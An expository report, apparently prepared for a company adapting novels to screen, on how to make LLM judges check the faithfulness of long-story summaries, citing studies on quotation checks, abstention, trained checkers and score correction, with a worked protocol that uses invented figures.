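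Extra material can also make a judge less accurate when the material is correct. On news summaries, a judge given the article wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When Kumar and colleagues added a good human-written summary, that rose to 70%. Their explanation is that two good summaries of the same article select different facts, so a faithful sentence may have no counterpart in the reference summary. A reference did help on questions with a single correct answer. The summary result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries, though two repeat runs gave almost the same figures. The company should therefore keep the writer's own synopsis out of the prompt, however accurate it is.

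A character graph or cast list may cause a similar problem if it is incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges had to decide whether cited documents were still in force, given the texts and a record of which documents had been replaced. When the researchers deleted entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer replaced documents than they did from the texts alone. A label warning that the record was unverified or incomplete reversed most of this drop for three of the four judges, but it also brought back their earlier false alarms. A graph of a script should carry the same label.

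Showing the judge the source may not help much with long stories. On a set of summaries from HaluEval, it raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge couldn't make use of documents that long, but these were news articles, which are usually shorter than long stories. Asking the judge to restate the source before giving its verdict lowered the figure to 66.5%.

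### Requiring a quotation

The company can also require the judge to quote the line that supports its verdict, and have a program check that the line is in the script. Kumar and colleagues tested a version of this by numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each reported error. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors the judge found dropped by only half a percentage point. With adaptations, the check would also catch a quote that the judge remembers from the novel but the screenwriter cut, because the program won't find it in the script.

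The program should not be too strict. *TenetBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow professional codes of ethics, required its judge to quote the part of an answer that broke a rule. An exact search found 62% of the 1,343 quotations. Another 288 failed only because the judge had left out formatting symbols, and 133 were shortened or reordered. The other 85, or 6%, were not in the answer.

A loose match, by contrast, can accept a misquotation. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that compares new research papers with earlier work, accepts a quotation when a score based on its similarity to the source text exceeds 0.6. One measure it uses is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words or punctuation marks and T is the total in both texts. "Sauron is pursuing Gandalf" and "Sauron is pursuing Frodo" share three of their four words, so the ratio is 2 × 3 / 8, or 0.75. A check that relied on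 this ratio alone would accept the wrong name. For a script, it would be safer to strip formatting and line breaks from both texts and then require the remaining words to match exactly. *OpenNovelty* also has a useful safeguard. If it can't verify the evidence that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty, it automatically withdraws that finding.

A real quotation may not support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice when a legal citation points to the wrong page of the right case. In the basic version, they caught 37% to 61% of these errors, because they tended to accept a page on the same topic without checking whether it made the same point. A story judge might likewise support the claim "Sauron is pursuing Gandalf" with a real line in which Gandalf talks about Sauron. A second model could check the claim against the quotation, but it should also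 see the surrounding scene, since the readers' quotations in FABLES were often too short to settle a claim.

Thai and Iyyer's experiment is the closest test of quoting from whole novels. On 40 of the cases, Gemini found the missing quotation 25 times and a human expert who knew the books found it 22 times. Some of the other passages the expert chose were reasonable alternatives. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, found 29.1% of all the quotations. All the models tended to quote too much, and Gemini's quotations averaged three times the length of the missing ones. The researchers tried to remove cases that a model could answer from memory, but the novels are famous, and scores on new novels could be lower.

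Some correct verdicts can't be backed by a quotation. For example, no passage in *Yellowface* shows that Patricia Liu never confronts June. The company should therefore require quotations when the judge accepts a claim or marks it as contradicted by the script, but not when it rejects a claim as unsupported.

### Training a checker

If prompting isn't enough, the company could train its own judge. Pham and colleagues trained three small models on 16,000 claims, each paired with the full text of the book. To produce the claims, Claude outlined every chapter of a novel and GPT-4o summarised the book. Claude then used the outlines and summary to write true claims, a false version of each, and an explanation citing the relevant chapters. Each claim cost about 5 cents. The researchers checked 66 claims by hand and found no faults in 83% of them.

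| Model | Own test, before | Own test, after | NoCha, before | NoCha, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 76.0% | 16.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.0% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 32.4% |

These figures are pair accuracies. On NoCha, the trained models were only about 7 points better than guessing. Part of the gap between the two tests probably comes from the finer details in NoCha's human-written claims, as Pham and colleagues suggest. The models' limited ability to combine evidence may also contribute. Training on claims about single chapters worked better than training on claims that spanned several chapters, even when the test claims spanned several. Nearly half of a sample of NoCha pairs needed evidence from across the book.

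Without the book or its title, the trained models scored 14% to 25%, so they had not simply learned to spot false claims by their wording. But they were weaker on false claims, which matter most to a factuality judge. Among the trained Qwen model's mistakes on claims spanning several chapters, Pham and colleagues found 97 false claims it had accepted and 37 true ones it had rejected.

This training probably doesn't teach a model to rely on the text over its memory, because the books were unaltered published novels. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on cases where the text contradicts the model's prior knowledge, but they did not try it. The company could make such cases from its older scripts by changing who commits the murder and adjusting every scene that mentions it.

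A full training run took about 50 hours on eight graphics processors and cost roughly $800. On NoCha, the trained models still scored far below the best commercial model of the time. Training a small judge therefore makes sense mainly if scripts can't leave the company's own computers. The company would need to test the judge on claims written by people, because a high score on machine-written claims would not show that it works.

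### Letting the judge answer "cannot tell"

A judge that sees only a few passages should be able to answer "cannot tell" when they don't settle the claim. This option is needed less often when a judge has the whole script, because a claim that nothing in the script supports is unfaithful. Such a judge should answer "cannot tell" only when the relevant passage is ambiguous.

Offering the option doesn't ensure a model will use it. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models often answer questions that have no answer, and that more accurate models are not better at declining. Joren and colleagues similarly found that models seldom decline once they have some text, even if it is insufficient. To test its judge, the company can pair some claims with passages from an unrelated chapter. If the judge still labels most of those claims true or false, the option isn't working.

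Abstentions also make accuracy harder to interpret. Suppose a judge decides 80 of 100 claims and gets 72 right. Its accuracy is 90%, but would have been 82% if it had guessed on the other 20 and got half right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports accuracy on 208 and 202 ratings of conversations for two judges that could abstain, compared with 225 for versions that could not. The company should always report the share of claims the judge decided alongside its accuracy.

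### Correcting the score with hand-labelled claims

None of these remedies shows how accurate the judge is on a particular story. For that, someone has to label some of the claims by hand. The labels can also correct the judge's average score, using a formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted from medical screening:

corrected score = (p + u − 1) / (u + f − 1)

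- p is the share of all claims that the judge accepts
- f is the share of faithful claims that it accepts
- u is the share of unfaithful claims that it rejects

If a judge accepts 85% of a summary's claims, with f = 0.95 and u = 0.60, the corrected score is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%.

The formula still works if the new summary has more errors than the labelled one, provided that f and u stay the same, but the judge's memory of a story can change both. A judge might reject 80% of the false claims about a famous film and 60% of those about an unproduced script, so the company can't measure u on the film and use that value for the script.

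Correcting a judge's scores with error rates measured elsewhere can make them less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33.0 points. The labelled claims therefore have to come from the new story, and from each summariser if the company wants to compare summarisers.

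The denominator of the formula, u + f − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When J is low, small errors in u and f cause large errors in the corrected score. In FABLES, J works out to about 0.55 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.33 for GPT-4 Turbo. A judge that accepted every claim would be correct on about 90% of them but have a J of 0. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns about this case and adds that running the judge on more claims can't remove the uncertainty from having few human labels.

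In one example by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, about 200 labels narrow the 95% interval for the corrected score to less than 10 points. But averaging the same labels without the judge can give a more precise estimate. By their formula, if 90% of claims are faithful, a judge has to classify about 93% of faithful claims and 93% of unfaithful claims correctly before the correction is worth using. In FABLES, Claude 3 Opus was far less accurate than that on unfaithful claims. For a one-page summary with 20 claims, a reader should check all 20. A judge is useful when there are too many claims to check, and then mainly for choosing which ones a person should look at.

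### A protocol for one new novel

Suppose the company wants to adapt a novel published last month, and a model has written a chapter-by-chapter summary of it with 600 claims. The numbers below are invented. The steps would be the same for a script.

1. Use memory probes to check that the judge doesn't already know the plot. If it does, the results won't show how it performs on unfamiliar stories.
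2. Give the judge the whole novel with numbered paragraphs, one claim at a time and no synopsis. Ask it to reason step by step, use only the text, and answer "supported", "unsupported", "contradicted" or "cannot tell". Require a quotation for "supported" and "contradicted". Don't change these settings after seeing the results.
3. Run 50 of the claims with the text of a different novel. The judge should accept almost none of them. If it accepts many, it is relying on memory or plausibility.
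4. Run all 600 claims with the right novel. If a program can't find a quotation, change the verdict to "cannot tell".
5. Have someone who has read the novel label every claim the judge did not accept and a random fifth of those it did. Mix the claims together and hide the verdicts. A second reader should label about 50 of them to show how often people disagree.

| Judge's verdict | Claims | Labelled by hand | Found unfaithful | Estimated unfaithful in all |
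|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 510 | 102 | 4 | 20 |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 75 | 75 | 45 | 45 |
| Cannot tell | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 600 | 192 | 54 | 70 |

The reader found 4 errors among a fifth of the accepted claims, so the full set probably contains about 20. About 88% of the summary's claims are therefore faithful, although the judge accepted only 85%. This method doesn't need the correction formula, because the reader checked every claim the judge didn't accept and a random sample of the rest.

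If "cannot tell" counts as a flag, the judge caught 50 of about 70 errors (71% recall), and 50 of its 90 flags were correct (56% precision). J was about 0.64. The recall is uncertain because it depends on those 4 errors. The judge could plausibly have missed anywhere from 8 to 49 errors, which puts recall between 51% and 86% and the share of faithful claims between about 84% and 90%. These ranges would be somewhat wider if errors cluster in certain chapters. The company should report them along with the number of "cannot tell" verdicts, the share of quotations the program couldn't find, the result with the wrong novel, and how often the two readers agreed.

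It should also decide in advance when to reject the judge's scores. Fiedler treats a low J as a warning but gives no pass mark, so the limits depend on how much harm a missed error would do. One reasonable rule is to reject the scores if the judge may be missing more than half of the errors, a test this judge only just passes. Others are to reject them if the judge accepts more than a few claims when given the wrong novel, or if the two readers disagree so often that their labels can't show whether the judge is right.

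The 192 labels would cost about $320 at the rate Kim and colleagues paid, and labelling all 600 claims by hand would cost $990. Running the judge would cost about $190 at Karpinska and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o, so using it with the 192 labels would save about half the money, not counting the time to read the novel. The company can still use the flags even if it rejects the scores. Correcting the 54 errors that the reader found would leave about 16 in the summary, or fewer than 3% of its claims.
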